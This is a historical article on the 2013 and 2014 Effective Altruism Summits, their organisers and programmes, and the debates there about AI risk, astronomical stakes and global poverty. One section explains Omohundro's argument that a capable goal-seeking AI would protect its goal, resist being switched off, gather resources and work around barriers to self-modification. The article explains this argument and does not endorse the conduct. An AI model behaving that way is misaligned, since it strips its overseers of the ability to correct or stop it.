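# AI risk and existential risk at the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014

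## What were the 2013 and 2014 Effective Altruism Summits, and who took part?

Leverage Research, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the two Effective Altruism Summits in the San Francisco Bay Area, one in the summer of 2013 and one in August 2014. The summits brought together animal advocates, people who compared charities for the global poor, and people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human history. In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, took over the series and renamed it Effective Altruism Global.

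### The movement in mid-2013

Effective altruism (EA) is the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and acts on the answer. About six weeks before the first Summit, a TED talk came out in which the philosopher Peter Singer explained the idea to a general audience. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) quoted Singer in his newsletter as saying that EA "combines both the heart and the head", meaning that compassion moves people to help and reasoning keeps their help from being wasted.

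The effective altruism organisations were still young at the time of the summits. Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities did the most with a donation. In Oxford, Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ord and MacAskill (2016) recalled in a conference keynote that it began with 23 members. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, followed in 2011. Late that year, seventeen people around the two Oxford groups voted to call their joint legal umbrella the "Centre for Effective Altruism". According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, they did not intend the umbrella to have a public face, but "effective altruism" caught on as the movement's name anyway.

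Another community had formed online around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009). Its members wanted to reason more accurately, including about charity, and many of them worried about AI. Ord was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he says he told the bloggers about GiveWell.

They worried about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The term is narrower than "global catastrophic risk", which covers very large worldwide damage whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered. In 2016, Ord explained how someone might come to share this concern. Natural dangers carry a less than 0.1%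 risk of extinction per century, but the thermonuclear weapons of the 1950s and 1960s gave people the power to destroy themselves for the first time. Ord argued that anyone who opposed those weapons for that reason has grounds to care about the next technology with the same power. Newcomers could still find this strange. MacAskill remembered thinking Ord was "literally insane" when Ord first raised existential risk with him in 2009.

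The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser directed, had worked on one such risk since 2000, for most of that time as the Singularity Institute. Its founders thought that creating Friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are safe and good for humanity, might be an unusually efficient way to do good. Early in 2013 MIRI turned from movement-building to research, and by the summer it had released six papers, including one on how an AI that modifies itself could approve a successor with the same goals. Private donors paid for all of it. MIRI had also created the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on thinking and deciding well. Part of the reason, Muehlhauser wrote in his newsletter, was that the spread of rationality and effective altruism would influence the setting in which people build powerful AI.

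GiveWell, by contrast, compared charities. It started with several fields, including schooling for disadvantaged children in New York City, but dropped the American programmes after concluding that the same money did far more for people in poor countries. Its top-rated charities for 2013 distributed malaria nets, treated parasitic worms and handed out cash.

### A week in Oakland

The first Summit ran from Sunday 30 June to Saturday 6 July 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, which volunteers compiled later, takes these dates from the event's website. The website's title placed the event in San Francisco, but Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who both attended, gave the location more exactly as Oakland, across the bay. Omohundro (2013) did so in *Effective Altruism Summit Talk*, a short notice of the lecture he gave there on Tuesday 2 July.

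Most of what is known about daily life at the event comes from *Effective Altruism Summit*, Holly Morgan's diary on the blog of The Life You Can Save, the anti-poverty organisation that grew out of Singer's work. Morgan, the organisation's former executive director, described living in one house with 75 other effective altruists, with another house down the road for sleeping. Muehlhauser put the attendance at "60+". The two figures are compatible, since his is only a minimum and some guests may have come for part of the week. The evidence supports only a rough total of between 60 and 80.

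On the Sunday, after some icebreakers, eight organisations introduced themselves:

- Giving What We Can
- The Life You Can Save
- The High Impact Network, or THINK, a network of student groups
- Effective Animal Activism, which later became Animal Charity Evaluators
- 80,000 Hours
- CFAR
- MIRI
- Leverage Research

Many of these organisations were connected. Ord and MacAskill name Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save and the animal charity evaluator among the projects that the Centre for Effective Altruism housed or incubated. CFAR came out of MIRI, and Leverage had founded THINK. The eight organisations introduced on the first afternoon therefore came from roughly three groups, one of them centred on MIRI.

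Morgan did not include GiveWell among the eight groups she named, but she noted that many more were present, and Karnofsky spoke about GiveWell's work two days later. *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* (2013), which Muehlhauser published the following week, lists GiveWell among the organisations that attended or presented. Muehlhauser wrote that he was pleased to see all the major strands of the movement in one place.

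Morgan described the week as roughly divided into "effective altruism days" and "rationality days". Monday was a rationality day, and more training followed on Thursday. CFAR's staff taught some of the classes from their ordinary workshops, and Morgan counted eleven sessions for each attendee. A session on procrastination taught participants to treat their future selves as colleagues, and to put a task off only if a later self would be better placed to do it. Geoff Anders, who headed Leverage and had attended a CFAR workshop the year before, explained why CFAR had been invited in its *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective*. He called rationality "an essential part of effective altruism" and said, without offering any measurements, that many of CFAR's tools could each raise a person's effectiveness by 10% or more.

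Tuesday was an effective altruism day. It opened with sessions on ideas that set the movement apart, such as replaceability (would somebody else have done this job if you had not?), multipliers (can a dollar spent here bring about more than a dollar's worth of good elsewhere?) and expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Morgan slept through these but attended a session on assessing evidence, where the presenter, Andrew Critch, let the audience decide how to divide the time among three topics. People could raise their hands for as many topics as they liked. About twelve hands went up for Bayesian updating (revising a belief in proportion to new evidence), six for arguments and seven for scientific evidence, so he gave the first topic half an hour and the others a quarter of an hour each. The count also suggests that the week was loosely run,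 since roughly 25 hands, some perhaps from the same people, would mean that many attendees were elsewhere.

Well-known outsiders spoke on some of the evenings. Singer spoke by Skype on the Sunday. On the Monday, Morgan heard Peter Thiel, a billionaire entrepreneur who had funded some of the groups present. The EA Forum history names four keynote speakers: Singer, Thiel, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

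### Berkeley, August 2014

For 2014, the organisers split the event in two. Ben Landau-Taylor (2014), in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, announced a conference on the weekend of 2 and 3 August and a smaller Effective Altruism Retreat lasting most of a week. The conference was to be larger than the 2013 Summit, to make room for a growing movement, while the Retreat was to keep the older format, with time for long conversations. The Retreat is therefore a better comparison for the 2013 Summit than the 2014 conference is.

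It is uncertain whether the Retreat came before or after the Summit. Landau-Taylor's announcement on LessWrong put the Retreat first, from 27 July to 1 August. Another, almost identical version of the announcement put it after the Summit, from 4 to 9 August. The Timelines Wiki gives the July dates but cites only the LessWrong post for them, so it adds no independent support. MIRI (2014) reported on 11 August that it had recently taken part in both events, which fits either order, though it named the Retreat first, which slightly favours the July dates. Every account gives the same dates for the Summit.

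In *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014), the organisers said they expected 175 people in Berkeley and called the summit the movement's largest gathering so far. No final count has come to light, even in MIRI's report on the event. A ticket cost $600, with discounts for people who could not pay that much, and the organisers promised that none of the groups involved would make a profit. One reader wondered whether $600 was a lot, and another replied that most business and nonprofit summits cost more than $2,000.

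Attendees had to apply. An organiser told one applicant that space was limited, so they had to be "pretty selective". By early July the Retreat was full, but the Summit still had places, and the organisers were particularly seeking newcomers who did not yet work on effective altruism full-time. The Retreat drew people who were already committed, and Anders later described it as a retreat for the movement's leaders.

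The organisers' list of participating groups for 2014 again included CFAR, GiveWell, MIRI, The Life You Can Save, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Leverage. It added GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers to poor households, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on existential risk. MIRI's staff gave four talks, joined a panel and held "office hours" where anyone could ask them questions. Thiel returned as a speaker. Robert Wiblin, who had spoken in 2013 on choosing between causes, also gave a keynote, according to a commenter in *Open Thread 2*, a discussion on the EA Forum.

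Leverage organised and hosted the 2013 Summit, for which Muehlhauser thanked it in his essay, and organised both 2014 events. Anders has described the 2013 Summit as the movement's first large conference, though the Oxford groups had already held retreats of their own. His explanation for inviting CFAR shows that he also chose at least part of the programme. Leverage then handed the series over, and *Save the Date for EA Global in August* announced that the Summit had been renamed EA Global and would be held in the Bay Area, Melbourne and Oxford in 2015.

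The second Summit also took place within weeks of the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book many in the audience had been waiting for, on what could happen if machines came to surpass human intelligence. It appeared in Britain in July 2014, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation (2014) reposted. On 1 August, the day before the Summit opened, MIRI (2014) told its supporters that the book was out in Britain and that Americans could buy the Kindle version. The printed book came out in the United States about a month later. MIRI timed an online reading group to that release and sent out the invitation, *Superintelligence reading group*, the same week. Some attendees could therefore have read the book before they arrived in Berkeley. At the time of the 2013 Summit, Bostrom's earlier papers were available but the book was not.

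### What records survive

The surviving evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from people with a reason to be enthusiastic. The announcements, and the comments under them, are good sources for dates, prices and formats, but they only describe plans. The newsletters come from organisations that were raising money at the time. In both summers, MIRI was asking for donations that backers would match up to $200,000. Morgan was not raising money, and her diary is valuable because she wrote it during the event, but she recorded what interested her and was often short of sleep. She missed every session on the last day and wrote instead about what she had taken from the week.

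Her account of the Tuesday covers Critch, Wiblin and Karnofsky, and even describes how Karnofsky numbered the raised hands during questions. It doesn't mention Omohundro, who spoke that same day about the design of intelligent machines. His talk is on record only because he posted an abstract and slides on his own website. The lack of any mention of AI in her diary for a given day is therefore poor evidence that nobody spoke about it.

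No full programme or list of participants is known for either Summit. Several recordings from 2013 went online, including Karnofsky's keynote, which one commenter under the 2014 announcement recommended to beginners. Less material is available from 2014. When MIRI reported on that year's events, it had no videos to link to. It posted slides for three of its four talks and only a title for the fourth, by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI also did not say which talks were given at the Summit and which at the Retreat, so it is unclear whether its staff were addressing a weekend audience with many newcomers or a smaller group who already knew the arguments.

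## What was said about AI and existential risk at the summits?

The 2013 Summit included at least two sessions on AI. MIRI introduced itself on the opening Sunday, and Omohundro lectured on the Tuesday. In 2014, MIRI's staff alone gave four talks. No transcript of any of these sessions is known, so the best evidence of their content is what the speakers wrote and said elsewhere around the same time. There is much more of this evidence for 2013 than for 2014.

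### MIRI's case for Friendly AI research

Morgan noted MIRI's introduction without describing it. She wrote only that the eight organisations' approaches ranged from effective philanthropy to high-impact technology and science, and to building the movement itself. *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) sets out the case MIRI was making that summer. Muehlhauser published it on 5 June, less than four weeks before the Summit opened. He may have put the case differently in Oakland, but he referred supporters to the paper in the newsletter that reported on the Summit, and MIRI referred readers to it again after the 2014 events.

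The argument starts from a thesis by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had recently completed his doctoral dissertation. He held that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Astronomy suggests that humanity could last that long and produce an enormous amount of good. Nearly all of that value would be lost if people destroyed themselves with powerful technologies this century. Even if they survive, a future dominated by conflict and poor decisions could be much worse than it might have been. Some things people do now affect which path humanity takes, and these can have vastly more expected value than actions that help only their immediate beneficiaries.

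This reasoning assumes risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its expected value. A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. If the future could hold trillions of lives, even a tiny change in the odds of that future outweighs most ordinary charity. People who reject risk neutrality, or who think it matters less whether future people come to exist, need not accept the argument. Muehlhauser listed rejecting such assumptions first among the ways the argument could fail.

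Beckstead's thesis is not specific to extinction or AI. He pointed out that a small, lasting improvement in values or social norms might be much easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. Muehlhauser added that ordinary aid could shape the far future too. His illustration, which he thought unlikely, was that solving India's iodine deficiency might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later.

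Muehlhauser's next premise was that machine superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, was probably inevitable unless a global catastrophe stopped scientific progress first. Once it existed, the values its makers had built into it could override every other trend. He compared this to sending a probe to distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. Nothing people do on Earth would affect those systems unless it changed what was in the probe.

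In a footnote, Muehlhauser gave a five-step version that Beckstead had suggested without necessarily endorsing:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. How machine intelligence unfolds affects that future far more than anything else does.
3. Any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better therefore has a very strong claim on our effort.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising project of this kind.
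5. Friendly AI research therefore has a very strong claim on our effort.

Muehlhauser called the fourth step "the most dubious part of the argument" and the least explored. To establish it, MIRI would have to show that Friendly AI research was not only useful but better than the alternatives. The alternatives he named were research on strategy for AI risk, better technological forecasting, better science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. The paper does not compare them. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion that October, a colleague of Yudkowsky's gave two reasons for having moved from strategy to technical research: nobody else was going to do the technical work, and some strategic insights would come only from doing it. The first reason gives the fourth step some support, because the first people to work on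 a neglected problem may achieve more than later ones. It does not show that the problem could be solved with what was known in 2013.

MIRI's leaders also disagreed about who should build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was more confident than Muehlhauser that MIRI should try. They compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would build one only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. He acknowledged that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building AI first. But he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, leaving too little time to work out the mathematics.

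### Thiel on technological progress

Thiel spoke on the Monday evening. By Morgan's account, he argued that the world needed new technology more than it needed globalisation, by which he meant copying useful existing technologies. He described invention as going "from 0 to 1" and copying as going "from 1 to many". Morgan asked him why technological progress was good. She thought it probably was, but technology had also put an unprecedented number of animals into factory farms. In her report, Thiel replied that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including people in the developing world, but did not address the animals.

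Muehlhauser gave a different reason for doubt in his paper. He wrote that faster development could increase existential risks, and that even if it did not, it had a lower expected value than reducing those risks. Anyone who agreed would have wanted to know which technologies Thiel meant, but there is no record that anyone asked. Morgan's short post on the talk does not mention AI.

Thiel was nevertheless one of MIRI's major donors. In a reply to DPiepgrass (2022), *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?*, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that Thiel was drawn to effective altruism mainly by AI alignment. (Alignment is now the more common term for making an AI's goals match what people want.) According to Gaensbauer, Thiel stopped giving to MIRI after coming to disagree with its pessimism about advanced AI. Gaensbauer was writing almost nine years after the first Summit, so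 his comment is weak evidence of what Thiel believed in 2013 and no evidence of what he told the audience.

Jaan Tallinn was the other keynote speaker with a known interest in AI. He later recalled using his reputation to take the AI safety argument to audiences around the world, which he called "a fairly uphill battle". AI would have been a natural subject for his keynote, but there is no known account of the speech.

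### Omohundro's basic rational drives

Muehlhauser's paper barely explains why a superintelligent machine would do harm if nobody wanted it to. Omohundro addressed that question in his lecture on the Tuesday, "Positive Intelligent Technologies". In his abstract, he wrote that intelligent technologies could have a hugely positive or an unexpectedly negative effect, depending on their design. He promised to discuss the "basic rational drives" that underlie them, and techniques for promoting good effects and preventing bad ones.

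He had been making this argument for years. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defined a drive as a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He explained the idea most simply in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript. *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) is a set of slides on the same subject from eight months after the Summit. The Oakland lecture probably covered similar material, though some of the later slides, such as one on Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind, report events from 2014.

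In Memphis, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He counted any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it was built. If the robot is powerful enough to change its own software, it has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game.

Changing its own software is also dangerous for the robot, because a mistake could alter its goal, so it has reason to study itself closely and work out exactly what that goal is. Omohundro expected such a system to end up with an explicit utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He relied on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New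 York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, paying for each journey and never ending up better off.

Omohundro's 2014 slides define a fully rational system mathematically. Let *U* be the value of a whole sequence of future sensations, and let *P* be the probability of that sequence given the system's actions. For each possible action, the system multiplies *U* by *P* for every possible sequence and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. No real machine could do this over many moments, because with *S* possible sensations and *A* possible actions at each of *N* moments, the number of steps grows as *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N*. Ten of each would already require about 10^21 steps. Omohundro's claim was therefore about approximately rational systems, which he expected to move closer to the ideal as they gained computing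 power.

Three further drives follow from the robot's single goal:

- **Protecting the goal.** If somebody changed the robot's goal to playing draughts, it would win fewer chess games in future. Judged by its present goal, that is a bad outcome, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- **Protecting itself.** A robot that somebody has switched off wins no games. It does not need to fear death to resist; it only needs to predict what being switched off would do to its results.
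- **Gaining resources.** Space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. The robot could use more computing power to plan better moves, and nothing in its goal tells it to care whom it hurts in getting it.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to goal protection. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. Another might add a desire for revenge, and let its rivals see it, to deter attacks. Much also depends on how designers word the goal. If they tell a chess robot to maximise the number in its internal record of wins, it can raise the number without playing any chess, but it gains nothing by doing so if they define the goal as winning actual games.

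He did not think designers could solve the problem by forbidding self-improvement, because a capable system would treat any barrier as an obstacle to its goal. If designers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build another machine to do the work instead.

Omohundro concluded more from the theorem than it supports. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not limit what they are about, so a perfectly consistent system could be indifferent to being switched off. A chess program that represents only the board could not take its power supply into account. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can predict the effects of their actions on the wider world, and he restricted it to "sufficiently powerful" ones. It also allows that designers could remove a drive on purpose, though this is costly according to the 2014 slides. He is still left with a serious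 claim, that people who give a capable machine a harmless-sounding goal and do nothing more should expect it to resist interference.

In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Omohundro argued that a rational system's goals are completely separable from its reasoning. He therefore rejected other people's expectation that intelligent machines would become ethical on their own. The chess robot could become much better at reasoning and still have winning at chess as its only goal.

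The slides also list remedies, including building cooperative goals into the machines and controlling them from outside with laws and economic incentives. Omohundro proposed letting untrusted systems act only through trusted intermediaries, which would require a mathematical proof that each action was safe and legal. Much of the difficulty would then lie in defining "safe" precisely enough for a proof. He also thought timing was crucial, because a system with far more resources than another can quickly take over the weaker one. People therefore have to stop a harmful system before it becomes too powerful.

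A listener who cared only about people alive in 2013 could reject Beckstead's thesis and still be worried by Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on how much weight anyone gives to the far future.

### Training in reasoning

The Summit spent far more time on reasoning than on AI. In Morgan's account, CFAR's eleven sessions over three days were practical training. On the Wednesday, CFAR staff took everyone to a shopping mall to expand their comfort zones by approaching strangers. One participant taught a stranger to play chess, and another offered to put the first scratch on people's new phones so that the owners could stop worrying about it. Morgan talked to about ten people and lost $80 to salespeople.

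A class on habits taught people to link a trigger to an action by rehearsing the pair for about ten minutes. Morgan's example was learning to talk to street fundraisers about effective charities. To make the habit stick, she suggested imagining each fundraiser's clipboard as a wad of donations about to go up in flames. Her other examples also came from everyday life or charity. From her description, Critch's Tuesday session on assessing evidence was general too.

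MIRI nonetheless saw a connection between this training and AI. In his July newsletter, Muehlhauser counted the spread of rationality among the "indirect efforts" likely to affect how machine superintelligence turned out. He offered no evidence of this effect, and in his June paper he had listed spreading rationality among the alternatives that might do more good than Friendly AI research. Morgan noticed a more immediate link, in that many of the people she met had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, where AI was already a common concern.

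### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on existential risk

Existential risk came up in at least one other exchange at the 2013 Summit. The evidence is in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (January 2014), a transcript in which Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the Summit. He did not say whether he meant Karnofsky's keynote or a private conversation, or what those opinions were.

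By January, at least, Karnofsky preferred the term "global catastrophic risks" and thought the distinction between these and existential risks was unimportant, since any unprecedented disaster might knock humanity off course permanently. Yudkowsky objected that a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's expansion was ninety times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but thought existential risks were improbable in general. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large slice for catastrophe and a tiny one for extinction, and saw little point in separating the two when so much guesswork was involved. Yudkowsky accepted the charts but thought climate change was a poor model for self-improving AI, the danger that worried him most. Such an AI "could come out of left field", whereas Karnofsky's examples mostly extended visible trends.

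### MIRI's talks in 2014

Landau-Taylor announced the 2014 events to LessWrong readers in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, writing that "more than ever, rationality and existential risk reduction are part of" the movement. He was inviting a community that already cared about both, so the line is partly advertising, but MIRI's part in the programme shows that existential risk had a substantial place at the events.

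MIRI (2014) listed two talks by Muehlhauser, "MIRI Intro" and "Steering the Future of AI", and two by Yudkowsky, "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations" and "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing". It gave the titles without summaries and did not name the panel's topic or the other panelists. The titles are too general to show which arguments the speakers used or whether they had changed their minds about any of them since 2013.

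MIRI referred readers to Muehlhauser's 2013 paper and to a newer, shorter piece, *Why MIRI?*, for the reasoning behind its work. In the newer piece, published in April, MIRI (2014) opened with the same argument as the year before, that future people vastly outnumber those alive now, so the long-run path of humanity matters most. MIRI had written the piece for a forthcoming book on effective altruism, which suggests that it still thought this was the right way to open its case to effective altruists.

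There is even less information about the other 2014 speakers. Gaensbauer remembered Thiel as the only keynote speaker that year, which conflicts with the earlier comment that Wiblin also gave a keynote. Gaensbauer did not say what Thiel talked about. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was among the participating groups, but no record of a talk by its staff has been found.

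## How was the far future weighed against global poverty?

There is no known record of a formal debate at either Summit on whether the far future or global poverty deserved more of the movement's effort. Three talks at the 2013 Summit came close to addressing this question, and at least one person there put it to Karnofsky. Papers, blog posts and a transcript from around the same time give the arguments on each side in much more detail.

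### Three talks in Oakland

Singer spoke mainly about building the movement, but one of his points concerned his best-known argument for giving. If you saw a child drowning in a shallow pond, you would wade in even if it ruined your clothes. Singer argues that you should be just as willing to give up about what the clothes were worth to save a child in a distant country. Morgan took from the talk that one charity proven to be effective is enough to answer the common objection that aid does not work, and she thought GiveWell had found one in the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

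This gives people a strong reason to donate, but it does not show that bed nets are the best thing to donate to. Someone could accept everything Singer said and still think AI mattered more. Singer also told the audience to avoid infighting, though Morgan did not say which quarrels he meant. Singer's own interests went beyond poverty, and seven weeks later he published "Preventing Human Extinction" with Beckstead and Matt Wage. The *EA Handbook* later included the essay among its chapters on choosing causes.

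Wiblin's session on the Tuesday was about cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems to decide where effort does the most good. He referred to the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. In Morgan's account, Wiblin said that the keys were probably somewhere else, but that it could still make sense to start under the lamp. She did not say which causes he meant. Global health fits the area under the lamp well, since researchers can run trials and count deaths, which nobody can do for human extinction. Wiblin also asked why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on cause prioritisation. He had the audience vote on which of the suggested risks were serious, but the result is unknown.

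Morgan recorded how Karnofsky took questions after his GiveWell talk, but not his answers. One of his answers at the Summit is known because Yudkowsky reminded him of it six months later. Asked about existential risk, Karnofsky had said roughly that astronomical stakes could become an excuse not to evaluate charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Karnofsky agreed that he had said it, and Yudkowsky admitted that it had "rather shocked" him. There is no other known record of anyone arguing about the ranking at the Summit.

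### The astronomical stakes

Muehlhauser opened his case for Friendly AI research by arguing that the future could hold so much good that a tiny change in the odds of achieving it outweighs most ordinary charity. Karnofsky distrusted this argument, which depends on counting people's welfare equally no matter when they live.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives might be at stake. Our galaxy's supercluster has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for every second that settling those stars was delayed. Computers powered by the stars could run many more simulated minds, about 10^38 by his estimate.

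Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Extinction would waste all of the time available, while a delay wastes only a small part. Since galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He advised utilitarians, who aim to maximise total welfare, to simplify that aim to "Minimize existential risk!"

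Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defended the moral assumptions behind the argument. He used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to argue that timing does not matter in itself. If someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the injury is the same whether it happens 10 or 110 years from now. An economist who discounted future harms by 5% a year would have to call the earlier injury over a hundred times worse. Beckstead also assumed that an extra period in which people live good lives makes history as a whole better, and by the same amount however well other periods have gone.

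Beckstead then estimated how long humanity's future might last. He gave humanity's descendants at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if they did, at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these chances by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compared this with making the present century go twice as well for the whole world, which would be worth one extra century. By this calculation, the reduction in risk is at least 100 times better.

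The two 1% figures are guesses. Beckstead argued that anyone who gave a lower figure would be claiming more certainty about the distant future than anyone can have. Karnofsky later called this general way of reasoning absurd, because it treats having no idea as grounds for a minimum probability. Yudkowsky said he had also tried to explain to people what was wrong with it. Beckstead acknowledged that his case was speculative and wrote that he did not have "great confidence" in his thesis.

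His comparison also left out ripple effects, the indirect consequences of ordinary actions, such as the extra thinkers in Muehlhauser's iodine example. In another rough calculation, Beckstead supposed that speeding up progress by a year would slightly shorten the period in which nuclear war was a danger. This effect alone added 100 expected years, though he accepted that faster progress might be harmful under different assumptions.

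Beckstead also suggested that saving a life in a poor country might have substantially smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country. If so, GiveWell's reason for sending money abroad, that it did far more good there, would not be decisive for someone who cared mainly about the far future. Still, Beckstead did not recommend putting everything into one risk. When a philanthropist asked Beckstead and Shulman what they would do with unlimited money, they answered in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (2013) that they would systematically examine a wide variety of causes.

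### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky's disagreement

In the fullest surviving exchange about the ranking, on 16 January 2014, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and others tried to work out why they disagreed. Karnofsky began by drawing a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He thought nobody fully understood the rise, and that it might depend on norms of cooperation, scientific culture or some other ingredient that people could lose without noticing. He therefore thought a disaster might do permanent damage even if it left billions of people alive.

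Suppose, using invented figures, that the whole value of the future is 1. Catastrophe A has a 10% probability and, if it happens, a 1% chance of being permanent, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Catastrophe B has a 1% probability but a 90% chance of being permanent, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The expected loss from B is nine times as large, even though A is ten times as likely.

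Karnofsky doubted that anyone knew the inputs. If A's chance of being permanent were 10% instead of 1%, its expected loss would rise to 0.01, and A would be slightly worse than B. No global civilisation has ever collapsed and tried to recover, so there is little evidence for choosing between 1% and 10%.

Yudkowsky drew a diagram to explain why self-improving AI worried him more than dangers that extend present trends. One branch was business as usual, and on the other "something weird happens". He expected both the greatest dangers and the route to the stars to lie on the second branch. He imagined a world that had eliminated malaria, improved African governments and brought everyone up to rich-country living standards. Then one night an AI begins improving itself, and by the next day it has transformed the Earth into something of little value. He put the probability that AI would be decisive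 at over 50%, so he did not regard his case as a bet on a remote possibility. Karnofsky thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well if it came at all. Yudkowsky asked whether this difference explained their whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it might.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether making the world richer would make it safer. Karnofsky pointed out that wealth had made both GiveWell and MIRI possible, and that Bill Gates might have been working on global catastrophic risks if African health problems had not needed him. He expected faster progress to reduce most dangers, as long as more people worked on protection than on destruction. Muehlhauser worried that growth would speed up the building of AI more than research on Friendly AI, because many teams can work on building AI in parallel, while he thought the safety research had to proceed step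 by step. Karnofsky compared growth to a giant wave that was good overall, and said MIRI was worried about one fish that the wave was pushing along. If Muehlhauser was right, a donation that speeds up growth could do harm as well as good.

Another dispute concerned the "1" in the illustration. Karnofsky would assume for the sake of argument that the future was worth an enormous number of lives, which he called *N*, but he did not believe it firmly enough to act on it. One of his colleagues at GiveWell thought that people could not affect the far future and should deal with present suffering. Karnofsky gave this view nearly equal weight and refused to favor the other view just because its number was bigger.

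Yudkowsky answered with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer a dollar but has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. Altruists who acted only on what they thought most likely to happen would keep buying the tickets, even though each one costs the other person $10 on average. Karnofsky replied that he treated well-supported probabilities differently from speculative ones. That would allow him to refuse the tickets, whose odds are known, while staying cautious about *N*, but he would still have to decide how much weight to give a risk that is both speculative and real.

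In practice, they disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought a cause was more promising if few people were working on it. Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him Bostrom's paper as proof that existential risk came first, although it doesn't discuss how neglected the problem is. Yudkowsky reread the paper and found nothing wrong with it, but agreed that it should have included a warning that charities focused explicitly on existential risk are not necessarily the best way to secure a good future. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also thought that if malaria nets ever affected the galaxy's future, it would be because recommending them had helped GiveWell to grow. Karnofsky said this was part of his own view.

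### Is it good to create more people?

Karnofsky had a further doubt about *N*. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted to clean off the dirt, meaning the suffering of people alive now, but he was less sure about making the painting bigger, and suspected that beyond some size he would hardly care. Effective altruists had already argued about this on LessWrong the previous July, in the comments on Muehlhauser's essay about the movement's four focus areas.

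Muehlhauser had written that many effective altruists valued future people about as much as living ones, and therefore thought nearly all potential value lay in the far future. Adriano Mannino, who specialised in ethics, objected to the word "therefore", arguing that a person can care equally about everyone who will ever live without thinking it urgent to bring more people into existence. He quoted the slogan "Make people happy, not happy people", and Muehlhauser deleted "therefore".

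Philosophers call the opposing position a person-affecting view, because it measures an outcome by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On one version of this view, Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not dominate everything else. He added that the stakes would grow again if some living people might survive long enough to benefit from settling space.

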